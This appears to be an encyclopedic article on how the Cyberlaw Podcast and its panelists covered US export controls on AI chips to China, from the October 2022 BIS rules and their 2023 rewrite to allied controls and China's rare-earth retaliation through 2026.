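# The Cyberlaw Podcast on AI, National Security and US Chip Export Controls on China

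## The podcast, its speakers and how US chip controls work

The Cyberlaw Podcast was an American news and interview show about technology, security, privacy and government. Its host was Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer and former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. In the last eighteen months of its weekly run, which ended in April 2024, its panels repeatedly discussed the US effort to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Artificial intelligence (AI) was much of the reason for that effort, so the show also covered the AI contest between the two countries and the use of AI in spying, hacking and war. Many of the regulars had worked on national security in government. They gave their opinions and dated predictions within days of the news, before the outcomes were known.

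### From office arguments to episode 502

Baker, in *The Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast* (2014), traced the idea for the show to arguments in 2013 over privacy and security law with Michael Vatis and Jason Weinstein, two partners at his law firm, Steptoe & Johnson. Vatis and Weinstein had both worked at the Justice Department. The three settled on half an hour of legal news followed by an interview with a Washington newsmaker or expert. The early news was mostly about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA surveillance secrets in 2013. The national security law site Lawfare began carrying the show with its ninth episode, on 6 March 2014. Wittes, who edits Lawfare, told readers in *The Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast* (2014) that the site would have no control over the show's content. Baker also posted episodes on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

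By 2023 many episodes had no interview. The notes to one from that April, Baker's *Letting the Chips Fall* (2023), open with five sentences on the separation of Chinese and Western chip supply chains. They then cover spyware, North Korean hackers, TikTok, a Microsoft security tool, Italy's action against ChatGPT, a complaint against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a book on Chinese influence operations.

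On 2 April 2024, in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, Baker announced a break. The news commentary ended with episode 500 on 11 April, so the panels never discussed anything that happened to the chip controls after that month. Episode 501, on 22 April, was Baker's interview with the security entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch about a book on the contest with China. In episode 502, on 30 May 2025, Baker and the law professor Orin Kerr argued about digital searches and the Constitution. As of August 2026, the podcast's feed had no newer episodes. Bracy reported in *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law, dies* that Baker died while jogging on 30 April 2026, aged 78.

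### Baker and an earlier fight over export controls

Baker was the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994 and the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security from 2005 to 2009. Eugene Volokh's obituary, *Our Coblogger Stewart Baker Has Died* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), described his politics as "usually quite conservative". He also loved an argument. *Remembering Lawfare Contributing Editor Stewart Baker* (2026), by Antón, Chesney and colleagues, includes a tribute from Herb Lin, who directed a 1996 study of cryptography policy that Baker opposed. Lin recalled that Baker could frame a question so that his own conclusion looked nearly inevitable. Another friend, Paul Rosenzweig, admitted that Baker sometimes said something outrageous just to see the reaction. Both habits are worth remembering when reading anything he wrote about the show.

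Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, companies or uses. In the early 1990s the United States applied them to strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and Baker publicly defended the controls. Elon University keeps a passage from his 1994 *Wired* article, in which he drew on the Second World War to argue that encryption "is the kind of technology that wins and loses wars", so the country should be careful about exporting it. He also disputed the complaint that controls hurt American companies. Americans could still buy and use whatever encryption they liked at home, he wrote, and nobody was making firms weaken their domestic products. He thought keeping a separate export version was no great burden, since software firms already adapted their programs to each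 country's language and date system. Foreign governments had their own restrictions, he argued, so firms would need several versions even if the United States dropped its controls.

Two years later he wrote out the opposing case too. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Policy Debate* (1996) is a dialogue Baker wrote between "Business" and "Clinton Administration", and neither character necessarily speaks for him. Business argues that export controls can slow the spread of encryption from the United States but cannot stop it worldwide. A trade association had already counted more than 450 foreign encryption products, and more companies would evade the rules as evasion became more profitable. Business says controls could work only with tight coordination among governments and strict enforcement, and it sees little sign of that. The Administration replies that other governments share its worries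 about crime and security, and will put up their own import barriers if American firms start shipping unbreakable codes.

Washington lifted most of the encryption controls in 2000. Baker later explained why the NSA had fought so hard for them in an interview that he excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *NSA and Silicon Valley*. He said that codebreaking had helped to win the war, and that the agency knew this advantage was not America's "by birthright" and did not want to give up any of it. He was rueful about the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a spare key that the government could obtain, which the NSA championed while he was there. In an interview around 2017, he told the law firm Poyner Spruill that the chip had failed commercially and had probably prolonged the fight over export controls by several years.

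Most of the arguments in that staged debate, about foreign substitutes, lost sales, smuggling and allies who will not go along, came up again over chips. But chips should be easier to control than encryption, because anyone can copy an encryption program over the internet, while an advanced chip has to be made in a factory that costs more than ten billion dollars and that very few companies know how to run.

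### The regulars

David Kris, who gave the show's first account of the 2022 chip controls, had run the Justice Department's National Security Division under President Obama. Nate Jones, Kris's partner in a consulting firm, had worked on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Brian Fleming, a trade-controls lawyer at Steptoe and former counsel to the head of Kris's old division, hosted when Baker was away. Michael Ellis served on the National Security Council staff in Donald Trump's first term and became deputy director of the CIA in 2025. Rosenzweig had been deputy assistant secretary for policy at Homeland Security.

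Two of the others were law professors. Paul Stephan of the University of Virginia, author of *The World Crisis and International Law*, had been special counsel to the Defense Department's general counsel, and Jeffery Atik teaches international trade law at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles. The technologists were Alperovitch and Nick Weaver, a computer security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley who also runs a small drone company. Alperovitch, who came from the Soviet Union as a child, co-founded the security company CrowdStrike. He later founded a policy organisation, the Silverado Policy Accelerator, and advised the Defense Department.

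Jordan Schneider became the show's China analyst. He hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast about China that Lawfare also distributed, according to Lawfare's *ChinaTalk* page. Schneider was on the programme by February 2021, when he reviewed stories about technology companies and Chinese state surveillance, according to *NSA's Pre-History is a Love Story* (2021) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The show had discussed China and AI before he joined. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *An (almost) COVID-19-free episode*, Baker introduced an interview with the researcher Elsa Kania on the strengths and weaknesses of the US and Chinese AI ecosystems.

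Schneider's better-known early appearance came a month later, in episode 354. According to Baker's notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Xi Jin Ping* (2021), he was on the news panel and the interview guest was Ishan Sharma of the Federation of American Scientists, so CNAS's *The Xi Jinping—Josh Hawley tech consensus* (2021) is wrong to list the appearance as an interview. Schneider reported that China was telling some of its agencies not to buy Teslas, for fear of what the cars' records would reveal to American intelligence. He also described an unusual alliance of Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance against Apple's new privacy rules, and suggested that Beijing's worries about its big technology companies had causes beyond factional politics. Nothing in the episode's notes concerns chips.

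### How far to trust the show notes

Most of the podcast's written record is show notes, the summaries published with each episode. Most episodes in 2023 and 2024 ran 45 to 80 minutes, and the notes cover each story in a few sentences.

A January 2019 episode for which a transcript exists shows what the notes leave out. In the transcript from The Cyberlaw Podcast, Baker says Silicon Valley is complaining, through the *New York Times*, that export controls on AI will wreck the industry, and he passes the question to Jones. Baker's notes, *Pay no Attention to the Guns, the Flashbang, and the Handcuffs* (2019), reduce the exchange to one sentence in which "we" break down an "utterly predictable but undismissable" claim. They omit Jones's answer and add a verdict that could be the whole panel's or only Baker's.

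The same problem affects the episodes that matter most here. Lawfare's *Chip Wars* covers Kris's whole account of the October 2022 controls in two sentences. One contains the prediction that the effects "will be felt for years", but the page doesn't show whether Kris said this or Baker added it.

Even the authorship of the notes is not always certain. *Who Needs Hackers When You Have Balloons?* (2023) carries Baker's byline although Fleming hosted that episode, and the notes to episode 495 in *The Cyberlaw Podcast* call Baker "Stewart", as if someone else had written them. The wording also varied between sites. Baker's *The Xi-Hawley Global Consensus on Tech Platforms* (2021), the Lawfare version of the notes to episode 354, includes an extra punchline to a joke about Apple and the FBI that is missing from the Volokh Conspiracy version.

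So the notes are good evidence of what the panel discussed, when, and who led the discussion. They are also good evidence of Baker's opinions where he writes "I", allowing for his taste for provocation. They are much weaker evidence of what the panelists thought, and readers can't infer a panelist's view when the notes don't report one.

### Why AI depends on a few companies' chips

Training a large AI model means repeatedly multiplying huge grids of numbers. The work divides into pieces that can run side by side, which suits graphics processors and similar chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. A leading developer links tens of thousands of these chips or more. They must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the connections between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. CNAS, summarising work by its researcher Janet Egan, says the current route to breakthrough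 AI is to amass vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A developer who cannot get the best chips can use more of the older ones, but this takes more money, electricity and engineering. Controls on chips therefore work mainly by making AI slower and more expensive to build, and people disagree about how much that is worth.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips but has no factories, so it relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract chipmaker that manufactures other companies' designs. China's leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), is well behind TSMC. TSMC in turn depends on toolmakers. During the podcast's run, only ASML, in the Netherlands, made the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest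 circuit patterns on silicon. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and American ones such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the other equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory in the world uses American tools.

### BIS and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. It keeps a list of controlled items, using technical thresholds to define which chips and machines are covered. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions, and exporters need a licence to sell them goods that others can buy freely. Whether a licence is needed can depend on the product, the country, the buyer or the use. Exporters apply to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. Under its published rules, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal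 for some buyers.

BIS also relies on investigators. Lawfare's *Assistant Secretary Matt Axelrod on Enforcing Export Controls* notes that the Trump and Biden administrations found new uses for export controls against China and Russia, and then had to enforce them. The controls also raise a commercial concern. ITIF's *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf* (2023), a podcast from a technology policy think tank, discusses how to keep advanced technology from hostile militaries without locking American firms out of world markets. Chip companies fund the next generation of products with sales of the current one, so lost Chinese revenue could eventually reduce the US lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

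US export law covers goods that leave the United States, and American-made goods wherever they go afterwards. It also covers foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually a quarter for China. These rules don't cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because it has hardly any American parts. The American contribution is in the factory's equipment and the software used to design the chip.

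The foreign direct product rule covers that case. A foreign-made item can fall under American law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule applies only if the item is also destined for a country, company or use that BIS has named. If the item meets both conditions, the foreign manufacturer needs a US licence, even if the goods never enter the United States and no American takes part in the sale.

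The rule dates from 1959, but it became a major trade restriction only in 2020, when the Trump administration rewrote it to target Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Huawei designed its own phone processors in China, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. Because TSMC's production lines used American machines, shipping the processors to Huawei required a US licence under the new version, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

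A Taiwanese company obeys an American rule because it cannot run its factories without American tools, spare parts and software, and Washington could cut off its supply. This leverage may not last, since each use of the rule gives foreign firms another reason to buy equipment elsewhere. The rule also works only if the manufacturer knows who the real customer is, and a front company can hide that.

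Washington prefers that its allies impose matching controls, as they did in the Cold War through CoCom, the committee in which Western governments agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, the guests on Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), titled their article comparing the two periods "Hard Then, Harder Now". In October 2022, BIS acted before reaching any agreement with the Dutch or the Japanese, and applied the method it had used on Huawei to advanced chips bound for any buyer in China.

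## The October 2022 chip rules, the allies and China's retaliation

The podcast discussed limits on AI chips a month before the October 2022 rules. Episode 420, its first after the 2022 summer break, covered the news from August. Schneider summarised the new US law that subsidises domestic chip factories and discussed a corruption scandal in China's own chip-subsidy programme, which made Baker wonder "when we'll have our version". Fleming, who was new to the show, talked with Weaver about investment restrictions and the first export controls on AI chips bound for China.

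BIS had imposed those first controls by private notice. It reportedly wrote to some American makers of AI processors and restricted their exports to China, according to the law firm Fenwick's briefing *BIS Significantly Restricts Chinese Access to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Such a notice binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor could have kept selling a similar chip until the October rules, which applied to everyone.

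### What the rules controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rules on Friday 7 October. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two tests. First, its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to come to 4,800 or more. Later versions of the rules call this figure total processing performance. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, not counting working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

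The formula includes bit length because many AI chips can do about twice as many operations when each uses half as many bits. Without it, a chip's score would depend heavily on which kind of operation the regulators chose to count. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 5,000, just over the threshold. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold for link speed.

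The rules restricted a chip only if it met both the calculating-speed and data-transfer tests. A designer could therefore keep the full calculating speed, slow the links to other chips, and sell the result in China without a licence. BIS dropped the data-transfer test in the October 2023 rules.

The rest of the package aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a licence to sell to any factory in China that made logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would refuse by default if the factory was Chinese-owned, but decide case by case if it belonged to a multinational. Exporters also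 needed a licence for items that would help China build its own chipmaking machines.

The rules went further for "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and residents, who needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China even when the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside American law. They also needed one when they couldn't tell what the chips were for. The reason given in the rule is China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that sellers often can't identify the final use.

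*New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) is an interview that Schneider recorded for ChinaTalk. Wolf, a former BIS official who represented many of the affected companies, explained that since the Cold War, export controls had mostly covered items with some identifiable connection to a weapon, such as a chip hardened against radiation. The new rules went beyond such items. Modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need particular machines, software and engineers, and all of these now required licences. Wolf had no doubt that the overwhelming majority of uses of these technologies were commercial.

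He traced the change to a 16 September speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Wolf did not think the rules were a broad decoupling agenda, because BIS had tried to leave the trade in older chips alone. Baker's notes that month, however, described an effort to "decouple" the two countries' technology sectors. The rules' thresholds support Wolf's narrower description, at least for 2022.

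### Three episodes in October

Fleming presented the rules in episode 425. In the episode notes on The Cyberlaw Podcast's site, Baker called them "an earthquake in U.S.-China tech trade", though the word may have been Fleming's. Baker wrote that the panel agreed the rules would be a big deal for all American technology companies and, if allies stayed out, "probably a disaster for them in the long run".

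The likely reasoning is that if only American firms stop selling, Chinese customers will buy from the Dutch, the Japanese or the Koreans, so China loses little and the American companies lose a market. BIS knew it was acting alone. In the rule, it described the new control as "unilateral" and promised to replace it if an international export-control group adopted one. In the press release, it said only that the department had "briefed and consulted with close allies".

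In episode 426 Kris described the disruption to China's chip industry and its Western suppliers. According to Baker's notes, the Chinese government's response "remains uncertain". This modest judgement held up well, since China took more than seven months to impose its first notable penalty on an American chipmaker and three years to announce its most sweeping controls.

In episode 427, Weaver and Dave Aitel, a security specialist who had worked at the NSA, discussed a rumour that the administration might cut China off from American quantum computing and AI technology itself. They also discussed what this would mean for US chip companies. Baker did not record their conclusions.

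### Controls on AI models

The rumour was about two years early. BIS added quantum computers to the control list in September 2024, and in January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued the AI diffusion rule. Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025) went through the rule in *Lawfare Daily* two days after its release. It required a licence for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted many buyers depending on which of three groups their country belonged to. It also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and runs on. Exporting the weights amounts to exporting the model, since anyone with a copy can run it without its developer.

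The control on weights applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and whose weights the developer had not published. Heim, a researcher at RAND, said that no publicly known model met both conditions at the time. President Trump repealed the rule in May 2025, as Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier noted in *Rational Security* (2025), and his administration did not enforce the control on weights.

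In June 2026 his administration nevertheless restricted a model by private letter, as BIS had done with chips in August 2022. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and by Friday it was offline. In Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who had not seen the letter, said that it barred foreigners from using the model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could hardly check every user's nationality, so it had to withdraw the model from Americans too. The apparent trigger was a worry that users could get around the model's safeguards.

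The government did eventually control AI models, but its 2026 letter covered every foreigner, whereas the rumoured controls were meant to keep technology from China. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the model while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China. He thought export controls were a powerful tool, but said the administration had no international strategy for using them on AI.

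### Did the allies join?

Fleming and Baker's warning applied more to machines than to chips. BIS had extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips, so TSMC could not simply make AI processors for the Chinese customers Nvidia had lost. But if Tokyo Electron and ASML had kept selling freely, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA would have lost Chinese orders to them, and China would have gone on equipping its factories.

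Less than four months after the October 2022 rules, the United States had reportedly reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands. The panel discussed it on 31 January 2023, with an assessment from Nathan Simington, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (The Cyberlaw Podcast, 2023). Baker wrote that some agreement was essential for the United States, but that the details were critical for the other two countries and the Commerce Department would have to be flexible and sophisticated. By 23 March, China's ambassador had responded to the Dutch decision. In Baker's paraphrase, the ambassador promised to punish the Dutch but added, "We just do not know how yet."

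Alperovitch reviewed progress in episode 451, on 4 April. Japan had tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment, which Baker said would align it with American and Dutch restrictions. Alperovitch was right about where the allies were heading, but the new controls were not yet in force. Japan's, which covered 23 kinds of equipment, took effect that July. The Dutch began requiring licences for more of ASML's machines in September, and a year later added two older models that only Washington had been controlling.

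Some commentators doubted that the alignment was deep. OODA Loop's *China Fires Back in Its Tech War with the United States* argued that the solidarity might be "optical", because the companies involved were commercial rivals and South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers relied on China as a production base. South Korea fits the alignment least well, and the only Korean policy Baker mentioned in April was a set of tax breaks for its chipmakers.

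Even so, the two governments that mattered most for equipment did join, so the forecast of disaster if allies stayed out was never properly tested. American chip companies were certainly not suffering a disaster by January 2025, when Heim said that all the leading AI chips were American and that the best Huawei chip on the market was at least four years behind Nvidia's best. The "long run" isn't over, and the panel later worried instead that lost sales would help China build its own rival to Nvidia. But the danger raised in episode 425, that allies would take the business, had mostly passed within a year. Washington also had a reason to keep these allies close, and Heim pointed out that the diffusion rule put every chipmaking ally in the most favoured group.

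### China's retaliation

The podcast's best judgement about retaliation came before China had retaliated much. On 10 January 2023, Baker and Alperovitch reviewed the technology contest, and Baker thought the United States was doing better than expected. China seemed to be pulling back from its expensive attempt to lead in high-end chips. Alperovitch was less cheerful. According to the full notes on The Cyberlaw Podcast's page, any Chinese retreat was probably tactical, and China was still eager to hobble American companies where it dominated a market, "as in rare earths". This assessment follows Alperovitch's remarks, but Baker may have added it himself.

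China's first notable move was in memory chips, where it had no such dominance. In April, when Beijing was investigating the American company Micron, Baker predicted that China would "almost certainly not" keep allowing Micron's products. He was largely right. RANE's *By Banning U.S. Chipmaker Micron, China Hits Back at Western Tech Restrictions* (2023) reports that on 21 May China's internet regulator said it would bar operators of critical infrastructure from using Micron chips. Other Chinese customers could still buy them. The investigation had lasted less than two months.

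Atik covered the Micron ban on 31 May, and Baker wrote in his notes that China had retaliated "surprisingly weakly". *Decoding Beijing's intentions behind Micron chip ban*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, similarly described the ban as mainly a symbolic show of resolve by a government with limited leverage and few good options. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, focused more on the precedent, because Beijing had shown that it would use more aggressive legal tools against Western technology companies.

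Micron was also a shrewd target, because South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make similar chips and could take its orders. China could therefore punish an American company with little harm to itself and tempt an American ally. Leonard (2023), in *‘The time has come’*, reported that Republican lawmakers called for a tougher response, including keeping Japanese and South Korean firms from filling the gap. The damage can fairly be called "weak", but it is little evidence of what China could do in a market that it controlled.

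On 11 July Rosenzweig discussed what Baker called China's "most recent and self-defeating effort" to deter the West from decoupling. In Baker's summary, China hurried to retaliate and imposed supply-chain penalties too early, without "the leverage to make the punishment stick". The notes do not name the penalties, but they were almost certainly the export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, that China had announced eight days earlier.

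On 5 December, Stephan cited graphite, the main material in the negative electrode of most electric-car batteries, as an example of what he called a new mercantilism, in which countries depend less on one another's trade. The notes described China's announcement as "weirdly self-defeating", since Beijing was advertising that it would be an unreliable supplier. That phrase looks like Baker's. His notes that year repeatedly described China as hurting itself, in passages about undersea cables, a raid on a consulting firm, the July penalties and graphite. This was probably Baker's own recurring opinion more than a conclusion that several panelists reached separately.

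The argument is that a supplier who threatens to stop selling gives its customers a reason to go elsewhere. But switching takes years and costs money, and customers may decide not to pay. In January 2025 Egan observed that the United States and its partners had been discussing their dependence on Chinese minerals for eight or nine years without significantly diversifying. The announcements China made in 2023 were a clear warning and did China very little harm.

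In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, metals that are important for strong magnets and other products. EIG's *Lessons of the Rare Earths Showdown* (2025) described China as by far the dominant supplier, especially in refining, and listed semiconductors and military equipment among the products that need these metals. In October China announced much broader controls, which also covered goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Washington had used a similar method on chips. Trivium China's *Back on the Escalatory Spiral* reported that Trump responded within days with a new 100% tariff on Chinese imports.

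The tariff never took effect. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the October controls for a year. Washington in turn suspended a new rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. China had won a concession on export controls, which it had not achieved with the Micron ban or the graphite announcement.

Rosenzweig's point about leverage was therefore reasonable in July 2023, but out of date by October 2025. China's penalties in 2023 did not stop Washington from tightening the chip rules three months later. The claim that China was defeating itself has proved less accurate. On 1 December 2026, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) put China's share of rare-earth refining at more than 90 per cent. The warning in the January 2023 notes about markets that China already dominated has proved the most accurate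 of these judgements.

Beijing has kept the option of reimposing its export controls. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October 2025 controls by only two months while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It did the same for other minerals on 24 November, a week after another Trump–Xi summit, The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reported. According to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, this second suspension lasts until 27 January 2027 and covers China's 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as well as its stricter checks on graphite. China still bans sales to the American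 military and still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025.

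## The Huawei phone and the October 2023 rewrite of the rules

The podcast was on its summer break when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS, was visiting China at the time. Asia Times reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had traced the phone's processor to SMIC, which had apparently made it with its 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers refer to newer generations of manufacturing. BIS had written the October 2022 rules to keep Chinese factories from making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, so a 7-nanometre chip in a phone that anyone in China could buy looked like a clear defeat for the rules.

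### One chip and millions of chips

On 12 September Jones and Baker discussed the phone and what it meant for decoupling, but Baker's notes don't record their conclusions. A week later Atik reported that some observers were insisting the controls on chips and AI were already failing, though he may not have shared that opinion.

The critics included committee chairs in Congress. In a letter of 14 September, they told Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by the bureau's inability to write and enforce effective rules (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They argued that because American technology is so common in chip production, the reports suggested somebody had broken US law.

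At a House hearing on 19 September, Raimondo said the announcement had upset her but that the government had "no evidence they can produce 7 nanometers at scale", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’*. Baker reported this defence on 26 September and added, "But the Commerce Department would say that, wouldn't they?"

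The warning about an interested party was fair, but Raimondo's distinction is real. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest patterns. It relies on older deep ultraviolet machines, whose light is too coarse to draw the smallest features of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure, so its engineers expose the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure ties up an expensive machine and adds a chance that the patterns won't line up, so the factory finishes fewer silicon wafers and throws away more of the chips on each one. A company can make a working chip this way, but a million of them will cost far more than TSMC's would.

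The problem is worse for large chips. In the simplest textbook model, the share of chips that work is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. If a factory averages one fatal flaw per two square centimetres (D = 0.5), about 61 per cent of phone processors measuring one square centimetre would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of AI processors measuring eight, roughly the size of Nvidia's A100. Designers can reduce the loss by switching off the faulty sections of a chip and selling the rest. Even so, a factory that can supply a phone maker may be unable to supply a data centre, and BIS was far more worried about data centres.

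*Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a case similar to Commerce's. It says the phone showed at worst that China could find gaps in the controls, which still seemed to have limited how many cutting-edge chips it could make in the near term. The timing also supports Commerce's case. TechInsights had found a similar SMIC chip in a cryptocurrency-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the October 2022 rules, and SMIC had probably bought much of the necessary equipment while Americans and others could still sell it freely.

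Baker's suspicion was still reasonable, because Raimondo had said only that the government lacked evidence, three weeks after a product launch that had surprised it. Her reassurance held up poorly for phone chips, since Huawei went on to sell millions of the phones, but much better for AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, reported that on 4 October 2023 Raimondo told senators the news was "incredibly disturbing" and asked for "different tools" to enforce the controls.

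### Episode 478

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023, and the podcast discussed it a week later. Jones reported that the administration had sharply tightened practically every aspect of the rules. Baker suggested that the changes made the original rules "look like a failure that had to be overhauled to work". He made the same point in the Volokh Conspiracy headline *Administration fails forward on China chip exports*.

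Both there and in The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Administration Fails Forward on China Chip Exports* (2023), Baker said the original rules were eight months old, but they were a year old. Jones's summary was a little too strong. The Bureau of Industry and Security widened the chip controls considerably, but it also narrowed the restrictions on what "US persons" could do, for example by exempting clerical work, and it left most consumer chips alone.

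The main changes to the chip limits are easiest to see in three Nvidia products. The October 2022 rules covered the A100, which scores 4,992 based on Nvidia's datasheet and only just reached both limits.

Nvidia responded with the A800. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*, it has the same computing power as the A100, but its links run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. That put it below the link-speed limit, so Nvidia could sell it freely. In TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, an Nvidia spokesperson says that the chip "meets the U.S. Government's clear test". Nvidia later modified the H100, the A100's successor, in the same way and called the result the H800.

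BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the rules with more, smaller chips. Under this limit, a chip scoring 1,600 or more needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. If an A100 were cut into three, each piece would score only 1,664, but it would still need a licence because its density would be about 6.0.

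A lower tier covered weaker chips, which sellers could ship to China only after giving BIS 25 days to object. It included chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below this tier. The chip does 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a score of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

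| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rules | October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Below the limit | No licence needed |

The H20 has faster links than the A100, because the new rules no longer limited link speed, and its memory is about twice as fast. Running a finished AI model often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, so the H20 was much more useful for that work than its score suggests.

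### Failure or maintenance?

Baker took the rewrite as proof that the first attempt had failed. BIS had a different account. It had issued the October 2022 rules as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once but is open to comment and expected to be amended, and it received 43 submissions covering 78 topics. Consulting everyone first, or delaying the start by six months, would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts. Any numerical limit on a fast-moving technology will also need revising, because chips will improve and designers will aim just below the limit.

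This is a good answer for most of the revision, but not for the link-speed test. BIS had already set similar limits in a private letter to Nvidia in August 2022, so the A800 went into production that quarter, before BIS published the October rules. BIS didn't need a year of experience to discover this gap. It conceded in the 2023 rule that chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Chinese developers had about a year to buy them, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Baker was largely right about the limits for chips.

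His argument was weaker if he meant the whole package. The controls on chipmaking machines mattered more to China's ability to make its own chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security extended those in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau also put two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List. They would probably lose access to advanced factories as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

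### Gaps the panel noticed

That autumn the panel also discussed cases where Washington seemed reluctant to apply its own policy. On 17 October Atik and Baker puzzled over Commerce's decision to let South Korean memory makers keep using American technology in their Chinese factories. Samsung and SK Hynix had spent billions on those plants before the controls existed, and they make a large share of the world's memory chips, so cutting them off would have hurt an ally and raised prices everywhere. But the decision also meant that advanced equipment kept flowing to China, though into foreign-owned factories. The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the open-ended permission, then replaced it with annual approvals.

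American investment was another gap in the controls. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. Baker discussed the order on 6 September with Ellis and the lawyer Cristin Flynn Goodwin. The Treasury had begun with an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", a request for comments that comes before a draft rule, and Baker suggested replacing "advance" with "ambivalent". He was right to expect delay, since the restrictions took effect only in January 2025. They survived the change of president, and Congress wrote a version of them into law in December 2025.

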